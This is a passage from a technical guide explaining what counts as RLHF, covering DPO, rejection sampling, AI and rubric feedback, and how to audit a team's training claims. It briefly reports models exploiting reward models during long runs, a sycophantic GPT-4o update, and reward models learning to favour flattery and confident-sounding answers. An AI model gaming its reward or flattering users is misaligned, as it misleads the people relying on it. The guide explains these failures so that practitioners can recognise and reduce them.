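| Qwen3-8B-Base | 61.8% | 68.7% | 68.0% |

On-policy pairs worked better than an unfiltered collection from other sources, as the usual advice predicts. But pairs from other models did at least as well when chosen to suit the model being trained. Different judges supplied the labels, so the labeling varied as well as the answers. Zhang and colleagues also used DPO and a similar method, which train on a fixed set of pairs. They did not test a reward model that has to stay accurate as the policy changes, where stale data should do the most harm.

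The claim that comparisons must be on-policy is therefore too strong. On-policy comparisons are a sound default for long reinforcement learning runs, but there is less public evidence for them than their reputation suggests.

### When comparisons from other models are enough

Comparisons collected elsewhere are a reasonable choice when the policy won't change much. In rejection sampling, for example, the reward model chooses among answers from a model that stays fixed while it writes them. In Malik's experiment, the Llama-based reward models worked best for rejection sampling, although they worked poorly for PPO. Comparisons collected elsewhere are also reasonable for a short first round of training, which may show whether a larger contract with annotators is worth signing.

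A team can also train the reward model on answers from a close relative of the model it will be used to train. Zhu and colleagues trained a reward model, CodeScaler, on answers that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote during a reinforcement learning run, using unit tests to decide which were correct. Taking answers from the whole run gave them examples of many levels of quality. Training with CodeScaler raised the average score of the 14-billion-parameter model in the same family from 31.8 to 43.4, compared with 39.1 for training directly on the unit tests.

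A large general reward model was a poor substitute for CodeScaler. Skywork-Reward-V2, which Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million pairs, brought the 8-billion-parameter model to an average of 32.0 even with CodeScaler's safeguards against malformed code, while CodeScaler brought it to 38.6. CodeScaler had two advantages, specialising in code and judging familiar answers, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

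A team can check whether its comparisons are out of date by sampling 500 pairs of answers from the current policy, having two annotators judge each pair, and measuring how often the reward model agrees with them. Suppose it agreed with annotators on 72% of the old test pairs and agrees on 58% of the new ones. With 500 pairs the margin of error is about four points, so the drop is too large to be sampling noise. The reward model may still not be the cause, because two answers from a well-trained policy are often so alike that people can't choose between them either. If the two annotators agree on only 59% of the new pairs, more comparisons of this kind will not help much. If they agree on 75%, the reward model is missing differences that people can see, and the team should collect a new batch before training further.

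## Which training methods do teams call RLHF?

Once the people a team hired have carefully judged its model's answers, the team can train on those judgements in several ways, most of which people in the field call RLHF.

In the narrow sense, RLHF means training a reward model on human comparisons and then running reinforcement learning against it, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The term can also mean any training on people's judgements of a model's answers. Lambert covers both senses. His introduction presents the narrow version as the basic pipeline, and later chapters cover rejection sampling and DPO as other ways to fit a model to people's preferences.

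| Method | Data it uses | Reward model | Does the model write answers during training? | RLHF in which use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Prompts with answers to imitate | None | No | Neither |
| Fine-tuning on highly rated outputs | Model-written answers with people's ratings | None | No, models write them beforehand | Broad |
| Rejection sampling | Comparisons for the reward model, then prompts | Yes | In batches, before each round of fine-tuning | Broad |
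| DPO | Comparisons | No separate one | No | Broad |
| Online DPO | Prompts, and a judge for each new pair of answers | Usually | Yes | Broad |
| Reinforcement learning against a reward model | Comparisons for the reward model, then prompts | Yes | Yes, throughout | Both |

Fine-tuning on demonstrations alone falls outside both uses because nobody judged anything the model wrote.

### Keeping only the best answers

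To fine-tune on highly rated outputs, a team has models write answers, asks annotators to score each one, and keeps those with top marks. It then trains on them exactly as in SFT, treating them the same as demonstrations written by people. The team drops all the others, whether they scored 1 or 6 out of 7, so the model never learns what to avoid.

In rejection sampling, a reward model selects from a language model's sampled responses. WebGPT, Anthropic's early assistant and Llama 2-Chat all used it, but Lambert notes that no standard implementation exists and that papers seldom document choices such as which prompts to use. Many teams reuse their SFT prompts, which can cause some overfitting.

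One of those choices is whether to keep the best answer to each prompt or the best answers overall. Suppose two answers about candle wax score 2.0 and 1.2, and two about income tax score 0.4 and −0.5. Keeping the top two overall keeps both candle answers and neither tax answer. But the reward model learned from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so its training gives no reason to think a 1.2 on one prompt is better than a 0.4 on another. Keeping the best answer to each prompt avoids comparing scores across prompts.

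Rejection sampling can only select from answers that the model already writes. If the model gives a good answer one time in fifty, eight attempts will include a good answer only 15% of the time. A team can repeat the procedure with the improved model, which should give good answers more often.

Some researchers reasonably count these repeated rounds as reinforcement learning. A fine-tuning step on the model's own selected answers is, on average, the same update as a simple reinforcement learning step with a reward of 1 for each answer kept and 0 for each answer dropped. This is true only while the answers come from the current model, and training on answers from other models is imitation.

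### text-davinci-002

The best-known confusion over the term began with OpenAI's announcement *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (27 January 2022). It called RLHF the core technique behind InstructGPT, described the demonstrations, comparisons, reward model and PPO, and reported that the InstructGPT models were now the default on the company's API. In a footnote to the statement about the API, OpenAI said that the deployed models were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback data by a "similar but slightly different" method, which it promised to describe in a forthcoming publication.

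Customers knew the deployed models by names such as text-davinci-001 and later text-davinci-002. Many people assumed these were the RLHF models from the InstructGPT paper.

One result was *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which the AI safety company Conjecture published in November 2022 with "due to RLHF" in the title. Mode collapse here means that a model's answers fall into a few patterns. When the author asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?", it gave almost the same reply every time, often with over 99% probability on the next token. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the base model davinci spread its choices fairly evenly. When the author rewrote parts of the reply about bugs, the model usually returned to nearly the same final sentence. Making the sampling more random had little effect until the output became incoherent.

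RLHF looked like a good explanation because reinforcement learning concentrates a policy on high-reward answers, and the author thought the behaviour looked more like a goal-directed agent's than a text-predicting model's.

Then several sources told the author that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the author apologises for spreading the mistake and says that he had spent months discussing odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, none of whom objected. OpenAI later listed the actual method in its index of models as FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that annotators had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI trained the model's successor, text-davinci-003, using PPO against a reward model.

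The case that OpenAI misled people rests on the main text of its announcement, where it explained RLHF and then told customers that "these InstructGPT models" were on the API. OpenAI used the same name for the models in the paper and the differently trained models on sale. The only correction was in a footnote, which referred to a publication that was not yet available.

In OpenAI's defence, it attached the footnote to the sentence that needed it, and anyone who had read the footnote would have known not to assume that the deployed models used the published method. The Conjecture post's author admits to discovering the footnote only while writing the correction.

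But a careful reader could not have learned from the footnote what the difference was. The footnote called it slight, though replacing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning is a large change, particularly for people studying what reinforcement learning does to a model. The footnote is a good defense against the charge that OpenAI lied, but a weaker one against the charge that it misled readers. Nothing in this record shows that OpenAI intended the confusion.

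The author kept the observations, which the mistake did not affect. But the mistake undermined the explanation for them, because a model can evidently show mode collapse even when its last stage of training was supervised.

Even the corrected account is uncertain. A commenter on the update asked Jan Leike, one of the OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, which models wrote the outputs rated 7 out of 7. He answered "a mix of previously trained models", with few samples from base models, if any. He did not say how the earlier models were trained. If some were trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have learned its habits from their outputs, which would make RLHF an indirect cause. The index also placed text-davinci-002 in the GPT-3.5 series, while davinci was the original GPT-3, so some of the difference between them could come from pretraining.

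The next release seemed to offer a cleaner test, since text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 differed in the stage at issue. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which it called a "true" RLHF model. When asked for a one-sentence summary, text-davinci-003 averaged 42 words and text-davinci-002 averaged 23. Without examples in the prompt, the newer model was over 30% more accurate at sorting Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four examples, it was slightly less accurate (87.2% against 91.6%), but the difference was 11 reviews out of 250 and could be chance.

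We can't credit all of this to reinforcement learning, because OpenAI had not shown that the two models had everything else in common, including their data. Scale also had an interest in the result, because it had supplied human feedback for the newer model.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same objective as the reinforcement learning stage, the average reward minus the KL penalty:

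r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ]

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, and Lambert works through their derivation line by line. It comes down to three steps.

Step 1 is to solve for the best policy, π*:

π*(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_SFT(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over every possible answer y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The average of the objective divided by β is log Z(x) minus the KL divergence between π and π*. Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero when π equals π*, so no policy does better than π*.

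The formula raises the SFT model's probabilities for high-reward answers relative to low-reward ones. If β is 0.5 and one answer scores a point higher than another, the odds of the higher-scoring answer against the other rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4.

Step 2 is to rearrange the formula so that it gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[ π*(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

This looks useless, because nobody can add up Z(x) over every text that a model could write.

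Step 3 is to put this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula, which needs only the difference between two scores. Both answers share a prompt, so both scores contain the same β · log Z(x), and it cancels. Replace the unknown π* with the policy in training, and look for the policy that makes the annotators' choices most probable. With y_w the preferred answer and y_l the other, the loss is:

loss = −log σ( β · log[ π(y_w | x) / π_SFT(y_w | x) ] − β · log[ π(y_l | x) / π_SFT(y_l | x) ] )

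This is the reward-model loss with the score replaced by β times a log ratio. The ratio is the probability the policy gives the answer divided by the probability the SFT model gives it. The policy therefore acts as its own reward model, and a team can train it directly on a file of comparisons.

When training starts, the two models are identical and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the preferred answer's probability while halving the other's, the loss falls to 0.63. It falls to the same value if the preferred answer's probability halves and the other's drops to an eighth of its starting value, because the loss depends only on how much one probability changes relative to the other.

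Lambert describes this as a core weakness of DPO. In practice, the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers tend to fall, with the rejected answer's falling further. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be unlike any the annotators saw. He adds that the practical effect is not well understood, though it may help explain why methods that sample new answers can do better.

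### Does DPO count as RLHF?

There is a strong case for counting DPO as RLHF. It trains on the same comparisons a reward model would, and it aims at the same KL-penalised objective as PPO. If people made the comparisons, DPO uses human feedback as much as PPO does.

The case against calling DPO a form of RLHF is that it involves no reinforcement learning in the ordinary sense, because the policy does not write an answer, receive a reward and adjust. Several researchers treat DPO and RLHF as competing methods. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls DPO an alternative to RLHF in its first sentence.

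The difference between using a separate reward model and using DPO matters because a reward model can score answers that no annotator has compared, though less reliably. DPO's loss uses only the pairs in the dataset, so it doesn't measure new kinds of answers that the policy starts to favour. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar point and advises against DPO when the comparisons cover the possible answers poorly.

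Yang and colleagues go further and argue that the two methods have different objectives unless the SFT model is good enough to begin with. Suppose β is again 0.5 and the preferred answer's true reward is one point higher, but the SFT model gives the worse answer 20 times the probability. The best policy under the KL-penalised objective improves the odds by a factor of 7.4, which still leaves the worse answer 2.7 times as likely. DPO's loss also falls while the policy still favours the worse answer, because any improvement on 20 to 1 lowers the loss.

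That conclusion seems too strong. None of the three steps requires the best policy to favour the preferred answer. If annotators' choices follow Bradley–Terry and there are enough choices, DPO's loss is lowest at the same ratio of 2.7 to 1. The example is better evidence that a poor SFT model limits both methods, so a team should not expect DPO to make up for a poor SFT model.

The methods do differ when data is limited. When each pair has a single label, DPO's loss keeps falling however wide the gap between the two answers grows. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Fisch and others in which this often left even the preferred answers with almost no probability. A reward model can overfit in the same way, but the KL penalty still applies to every answer the policy writes while training against it.

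DPO on human comparisons can therefore reasonably be called RLHF in the broad sense, but not in the narrow one. A team that ran DPO and reports "RLHF" describes its data accurately but doesn't tell readers which training method it used. A phrase as short as "DPO on 20,000 human comparisons" would tell them both.

### How DPO compares with reinforcement learning

Experiments from 2024 mostly favoured reinforcement learning. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites 2024 work by Morimura, Wu, Ivison and their colleagues as evidence that DPO is more sensitive than PPO to data quality, and that choosing good samples helps DPO considerably. It also cites a finding that DPO's performance drops more than PPO's when the training data differ from the base model's training data. Lambert summarises the comparisons by saying that DPO and related methods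 come out "a hair behind".

A newer experiment helps explain the gap. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that writes the answers. Ordinary, offline DPO never updates that copy, while online DPO updates it at every step to match the model being trained. They also ran reinforcement learning with GRPO.

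For maths, an automatic checker sorted answers into right and wrong. For chat, a ready-made reward model scored the answers, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones were paired. The chat column below shows the win rate on AlpacaEval, adjusted for answer length and judged by a version of GPT-4.

| Training | Refresh of the answer-writing copy | Maths accuracy (Math500) | Chat win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
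| None (starting model) | | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9% | |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 steps | | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Offline DPO is well behind in both columns. The other maths results differ by at most a little over one standard error. Online DPO's lead over GRPO in chat doesn't hold in every test, since GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge (54.3 against 50.4).

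The DPO loss itself therefore did not cause offline DPO's weaker results. Offline DPO used answers from the model that Lanchantin and colleagues were training, so its pairs started on-policy and became outdated as the model changed. This is stronger evidence for refreshing the comparisons than most of the evidence in the previous section, although it comes from one 8-billion-parameter model. The chat results also rely on a single reward model, which labelled the pairs and helped choose the best checkpoint.

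The chat runs lasted 1,500 steps, so a refresh every 10 steps means 150 new batches of answers, and people could not have labelled those pairs in time. In practice, online DPO needs a reward model or another automatic judge, and the policy generates answers throughout training. It therefore lacks both features that set DPO apart from reinforcement learning, so a team that reports "DPO" needs to say which kind it ran.

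Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, show theoretically that RLHF, offline DPO or online DPO can each perform best, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is unable to represent what it should learn. They also construct a case in which only a few features determine the true reward, and a separate reward model recovers that reward from far fewer comparisons than DPO needs.

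Lambert still recommends that most practitioners start with DPO-style methods, because they are simple and let a team test changes to its data quickly. He thinks the starting model and the data matter far more than the algorithm. His advice is sensible for a small team, and the table gives such a team a reason to try periodic refreshes before building a full reinforcement learning system.

### When someone else did the RLHF

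Many teams start from a model that another developer has already trained on human preferences. If a company takes one that was trained with RLHF and fine-tunes it on 500 of its own support answers, it can truthfully say "our assistant uses a model trained with RLHF", but not "we applied RLHF", because the company itself only did supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

Fine-tuning services make this easy to blur. OpenAI lists three methods in its fine-tuning interface: "supervised", "dpo" and "reinforcement". In OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, customers supply examples of correct answers. The "dpo" option can count as RLHF in the broad use if people judged the pairs. The "reinforcement" option sounds closest to RLHF, but in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* a programmable grader scores the answers, so a customer can run it without any human judgements. (OpenAI has closed the service to new users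 and is winding it down.)

Inherited RLHF also reflects the choices of the original developer's annotators, who decided how cautious, brief or friendly a good answer should be, probably without the company's customers in mind. Their preferences may not survive further training, because the ordinary SFT loss has no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. If the 500 support answers are curt, the model may become curt elsewhere too, so the company should test the behaviour it hoped to inherit both before and after fine-tuning.

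A team can instead use a reward model that another group trained. Lanchantin and colleagues did this for their chat runs, using the open reward model Athene-RM-8B. If a team downloads a reward model trained on human comparisons and runs PPO against it, its training fits even the narrow definition, although the team has collected no human feedback of its own. Its assistant will learn the preferences of the annotators who made those comparisons.

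## Does it count if the judgement does not come from a hired person?

A team can run InstructGPT's training procedure, including the reward model and PPO, on comparisons that no annotator made. The software only requires a label showing which answer is better. That label can come from a customer's click, another model or a program that checks arithmetic, and the training loss is the same in each case.

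| Source of the reward | What people contributed | Did a person judge this model's answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Product users | A click on an answer they received | Yes |
| Another model | Instructions for the judging model | No |
| Public comparison dataset | Choices between other models' answers, or only instructions | Usually not |
| Ready-made reward model | Whatever went into its training data | Usually not |
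| Automatic check | A problem with an answer key or tests | No |
| Rubric | Criteria, or a request for a model to write them | No |

Lambert writes that many teams new to RLHF leave out human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. He also says that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI comparisons for the latest leading models.

### Clicks from users

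Users know what they wanted, which a hired annotator can only guess. They also send realistic prompts and see answers from the current model, so their feedback is on-policy without extra effort.

A thumbs-up rates a single answer, but the Bradley–Terry loss requires two answers to the same prompt, so a team can't pair a thumbs-up on a recipe with a thumbs-down on a tax question. To train on these ratings, the team needs a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. Lambert gives Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) as an example.

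A bigger problem is that most users never click. Suppose two versions of an assistant each answer 10,000 people. The plain version satisfies 9,000 of them, but only 1% of those bother to click, which gives 90 thumbs-up. The flattering version satisfies 8,000, and 4% of them click, which gives 320. If 10% of dissatisfied users click in both cases, the plain version gets 100 thumbs-down and the flattering one 200. The plain version's clicks are then 47% positive and the flattering version's 62%, although the plain version satisfied more people. (OpenAI named thumbs data as one contributor to the sycophantic GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025.)

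Some products show two answers and ask the user to pick one, which gives a proper comparison. But the user may have little basis for choosing. Lambert reproduces a pair that ChatGPT once showed him, whose answers were very similar in content. He also notes that users can think a reasoning model less intelligent if it replies too fast, so their choices may partly reflect speed. Image generators such as Midjourney fine-tune on which picture the user selects, but Lambert says some applications use such choices only to evaluate models.

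### Another model as the judge

In AI feedback, a language model judges the answers to a prompt, using instructions that people supply. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early case, at Anthropic. The team used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 model-made comparisons for harmlessness.

The team wrote 16 principles for the harmlessness comparisons. For each pair of answers, the software picked one principle at random and asked a language model whether A or B fitted it better. It recorded the probability the model gave to each letter, such as 0.7 for A, and these probabilities worked much better as labels than a plain A or B. The team then trained one reward model on both sets of comparisons and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

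Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels. However, the test put the human-labelled assistant at a disadvantage because it had learned an outdated standard. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it asked workers only for the more harmless answer, and they often preferred evasive replies. In the new test, it told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. This also shows an advantage of AI feedback, since a team that changes its mind can edit a principle and relabel everything by machine.

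When overtrained, the assistant that learned from AI labels became overly harsh or told people who had sent hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made the first direct comparison between human and AI labels. They had Google's PaLM 2 judge public pairs that people had already judged, and trained one policy on each set of labels. People then evaluated the policies.

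| Test | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the SFT model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies judged harmless | 88% | 76% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. The team also combined both kinds of label and saw no improvement over human labels alone.

PaLM 2 matched people's choices between summaries 78% of the time on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident. Lee and colleagues set this beside the 73–77% agreement among people, but the figures aren't comparable because those pairs are easier. Agreement was much lower, at 62.7%, for the smallest PaLM 2. Small models were also especially prone to favour an answer because of its position, so the team had every pair judged twice, with the order reversed the second time.

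A team can even do without the reward model. Lee and colleagues had a small language model rate each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, so training did not rely on old comparisons that could become outdated. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy whose reward model was trained on labels from the same language model.

### Replacing and mixing labels since 2025

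In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write that they use reward models to "capture human preferences", but the helpfulness preferences came from a model, DeepSeek-V3. It judged each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and the team averaged the verdicts. They dropped pairs whose scores differed by 1 or less and kept the winning and losing answers similar in length overall. That left 66,000 pairs. People contributed mainly through the prompts, some of which came from users who had agreed to share them.

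A separate safety reward model was trained on 106,000 prompts with answers that were marked safe or unsafe under written guidelines. The description of that data doesn't identify who or what applied the guidelines.

The last reinforcement learning stage raised the model's score on AlpacaEval from 62.1 to 87.6 and on ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3. Language models judge both tests, so the gains can't show that people would agree with those judgements. The stage used both preference rewards and rewards from automatic checks. Guo and colleagues used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because they found that using them for longer could lead the model to exploit the reward model.

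This is evidence that a team can replace human comparisons and still get a strong chat model, but it doesn't show what human comparisons would have added. The curation experiment by Liu's team, also from 2025, comes closer to showing that. Human checking improved their reward model far more than filtering by language models alone did.

Mixing human and AI labels is therefore attractive. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, describes work that sends difficult pairs to people and the rest to a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) cites a mathematical result on combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones to recover human preferences. This guarantee depends on its assumptions about the bias. Lambert knows of no study focused on the right balance across a broad range of tasks.

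Lambert puts the price of a human comparison in 2026 at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of an AI judgement below one cent. At those prices, judging DeepSeek's 66,000 pairs would have cost at least $66,000 with people and under $2,700 with a model, even with the model judging each pair four times. He advises beginners to try AI feedback first, but expects larger operations to add human data eventually. He writes that human and AI data are comparable in academic experiments, while leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

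### Errors that people and models share

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. This may understate the bias in human labels, because annotators share some mistakes, such as preferring answers that agree with their own views. A model that makes the same mistakes will look like an excellent judge when its labels are compared with theirs.

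In this invented test of 1,000 pairs, 850 are ordinary. In the other 150, the false answer sounds more confident than the true one. The people choose correctly on every ordinary pair but on only 50 of the other 150.

| Judge | Right on 850 ordinary pairs | Right on 150 misleading pairs | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model swayed by confidence | 800 | 10 | 91% |
| Model that checks facts | 800 | 150 | 85% |

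(The 10 pairs the first model gets right are among the people's 50.) A team that chose its judge by average agreement would pick the first model, which is right 81% of the time, over the second, which is right 95%. Reinforcement learning would then train the policy to sound confident.

We have good reason to expect model judges to share errors with people. Models learn from text that people wrote, and developers then train most of them further on somebody's preferences. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes how length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy correlate with human preference labels, and how reward models learn to score those features directly. Its experiments concern reward models and don't measure how often a judge such as GPT-4 makes the same errors as people.

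Models also tend to prefer their own answers to other models'. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 were trained from the same base model, so V3 may have favoured a familiar style. Averaging four verdicts with the order shuffled removes position effects and some noise, but not this kind of preference.

To find shared errors, a team needs pairs whose right answer it has established independently. It should report the judge's accuracy separately for each kind of pair.

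### Public comparison datasets

A downloaded file of comparisons may contain people's choices or none at all, and the columns look the same.

| Public data | Who or what chose the winner |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Crowdworkers in conversation with a model |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a website |
| HelpSteer3 | Vetted annotators, with specialists for science and code |
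| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, through scores |

UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3 show the contrast most clearly. GPT-4 supplied the scores for UltraFeedback, and Lambert explains that the dataset's makers derived the pairs from those scores. People wrote GPT-4's instructions, but nobody compared the two answers in a pair. The dataset is easy to learn from because GPT-4 applied one standard to everything, but it also preserves the blind spots of a model from 2023. Lambert credits UltraFeedback with starting the wave of DPO training. A team that runs DPO on UltraFeedback alone has used AI feedback, even though people often call DPO a form of RLHF.

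HelpSteer3 is human feedback in any ordinary sense, though its annotators followed NVIDIA's instructions and judged answers from other models. A company that downloads it gets careful judgements of general quality, but nothing about its own customers or policies.

Teams often mix datasets, which makes the labels harder to trace. Li and colleagues took their 48,000 pairs without critiques from several collections, including Anthropic's crowdworker choices and sets for code, maths and creative writing. In training, they treated each recorded winner as the correct answer, whoever or whatever picked it.

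### Ready-made reward models

A team that downloads a reward model relies on the judgements it was trained on without seeing them. How many of those judgements came from people depends on the training data. For Skywork-Reward-V2, for example, models selected or labelled most of the preference pairs.

Such a model can score general chat answers well at almost no cost, and it is a quick way to test a training pipeline. It has no information about a company's refund policy, and it may be unreliable on unfamiliar prompts. Wang and colleagues trained their own reward model, but when they used prompts unlike those in its training data, its scores became misleading and reinforcement learning was often unstable or collapsed. They therefore drew their prompts from the reward model's own dataset, which someone who downloads a reward model without its data can't do.

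### Automatic checks

When an answer is clearly right or wrong, a program can supply the reward. People write the problem and the answer key or tests, usually before the model answers.

Guo and colleagues trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, this way from a base model, without SFT. The reward had two equal parts, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning between the right markers. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team avoided learned reward models for reasoning because they had seen policies exploit them in long training runs.

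Because the checks rewarded nothing else, R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, was hard to read and scored only 24.7 on AlpacaEval. For the full DeepSeek-R1, the team added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because people prefer readable text. It encodes a human preference as a formula and needs no labels.

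A check can also be wrong about whether an answer is correct. If an answer key contains only "0.5", a student who writes "one half" may be marked wrong, and a program can pass every test but crash on a case that nobody tested. Even so, for maths and competitive programming, Wang and colleagues trusted checks more than their reward model, and removed such prompts from their RLHF stage. In early experiments, leaving the maths prompts in lowered the score on a maths competition test by 2%.

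Checks can also produce comparisons, without any person or model expressing a preference. Lambert describes pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one, or asking a model for a poem about a goldfish with and without the instruction that each sentence start with "g". The poem written with the instruction is then labelled the better response to the prompt that includes it.

The usual name for training on automatic checks is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. That name is better than RLHF because an answer key, though it is human knowledge, isn't a person's judgement of what the model wrote.

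### Rubrics

Many requests have no single right answer but have parts that a judge can check one by one. A rubric lists these parts, and a model marks each answer against it. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Half of the rubric's ten criteria are hard rules, such as naming exactly five artefacts and taking each from a different culture and period. The others are general principles, such as being clear and leaving out irrelevant detail.

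This works well for catching omissions, and anyone can read the list and object to it. But anything missing from the list earns no reward. In the museum example, no criterion specifically checks whether the artefacts exist. One principle covers accuracy in general, so an invented statue loses marks only if the judging model detects it. The general principles also bring back the weaknesses of an ordinary model judge.

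People may not have written the criteria either. Teams generally need a rubric for every prompt, and Lambert describes instructions that ask a model to write one, with 7 to 20 weighted items for a science question. Li and colleagues involved people more by training their rubric-writing model on human critiques, so its rubrics at least start from what people noticed in real answers.

### Following one reward back to a person

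Wang and colleagues call the first reinforcement learning stage of Nemotron-Cascade "Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback". The reward for one answer in that stage has this history:

1. The policy answers a general prompt, and nobody reads the answer.
2. A 72-billion-parameter reward model scores it.
3. That reward model learned from 82,000 comparisons.
4. For about 46,000 of them, or 56%, annotators had judged the two answers. On this branch, those are the last human judgements.
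5. The rest include the pairs in which an answer to an off-topic rewrite of the prompt loses by design. DeepSeek models wrote both the rewrites and the answers. The last human judgements here are the researchers' own, when they decided that missing the point should lose and inspected the rewrites by hand.

One can argue that this is human feedback because people made most of the choices and ordinary RLHF has the same gap at steps 1 and 2. Bai and colleagues point out that even in standard RLHF, the reward comes from a model rather than immediate human oversight. If that gap ruled out the name, InstructGPT's training would not count as using human feedback either.

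The argument against counting it is that no annotator judged Nemotron-Cascade's own answers, and up to 44% of the comparisons had no human choice behind them. A customer who hears "human feedback" probably won't expect either. Still, the argument for counting it is stronger, because one can point to the people and the choices they made. The description "RLHF, with 56% of comparisons labelled by people" would be accurate and leave little to dispute.

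DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward has no such people behind its 66,000 verdicts. DeepSeek-V3's standards came partly from V3 itself, since *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions during its training. Guo and colleagues report that some of the web pages used in pretraining contained many answers from OpenAI's models, which may have carried over some of the preferences of OpenAI's annotators. But if such remote influence counted as human feedback, so would pretraining on web text. DeepSeek's helpfulness training is accurately called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

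## What should one ask the team, and which records confirm the answers?

Five questions are enough to identify the method a team used, and a record can confirm each answer. The questions should go to the engineer who started the training runs, who can usually explain in ten minutes what the team did. A manager or salesperson may only know a colleague's summary.

### Which model did the team start from, and what training had it already had?

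The answer should give the model's exact name and version. "Llama" is too vague, because Meta has released both base and chat models under that name.

If the team started from a base model, one should next ask where the demonstrations came from. If it started from a released chat model, it may be counting the original developer's RLHF as its own, so one should ask what it added. If it only wrote instructions in a prompt, it did no training, and the other questions are for the original developer.

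The record to ask for is the training configuration, the settings file that the software reads when a run starts. It lists the starting model and the dataset. A team that trained anything also has a new file of weights. This file may be small, because many teams leave the original model unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights used with it.

### What did a person see and produce in one labelling task?

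If there is time for only one question, the best one is what an annotator saw on the screen. An engineer can describe that, whereas almost anything can count as "feedback".

| The person saw | The person produced | The team has | Ask next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt | An answer | A demonstration | Did anyone also compare the model's answers? |
| A prompt and the model's draft | A corrected draft | A demonstration, and possibly a comparison | Did the team keep the original draft? |
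| A prompt and several answers | A choice or a ranking | One or more comparisons | Which model wrote the answers? |
| A prompt and one answer | A score or a thumbs-up | A rating | What happened to answers with low ratings? |
| Nothing | Nothing, or only general criteria | AI feedback or an automatic check | Which model or program decided? |

A corrected draft can also serve as a comparison because the editor presumably thought the new version was better than the old one.

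The annotator instructions and a few rows of the data will confirm the answer. It's best to choose the row numbers yourself, say 17, 1,204 and 3,981, because a team choosing its own examples will naturally pick tidy ones. Columns headed "chosen" and "rejected" don't show who did the choosing. For that, look for an annotator number and a time. If 5,000 judgements all have times within the same 40 minutes, about two per second, a program probably made them. (The times might also show when someone uploaded the file, so ask.)

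### Is there a reward model, and what did it learn from?

If there is no reward model, the team may have done supervised fine-tuning or DPO, or taken its rewards from an automatic check. The next question will distinguish these. If there is a reward model, one should ask whose choices it was trained on: those of the team's own annotators, people who labelled a public dataset, or another model. Some engineers also use "reward model" to mean a chat model that they have only prompted to rate answers from 1 to 10. In that case, one should ask to see the prompt.

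The next question is what the team used the reward model for. The configuration for training the assistant should point to the reward model's file. If it doesn't, the team may have used the reward model earlier to filter answers or label pairs, and the scripts that prepared the data will show this. If no script or configuration mentions the reward model, it probably had no effect on the assistant.

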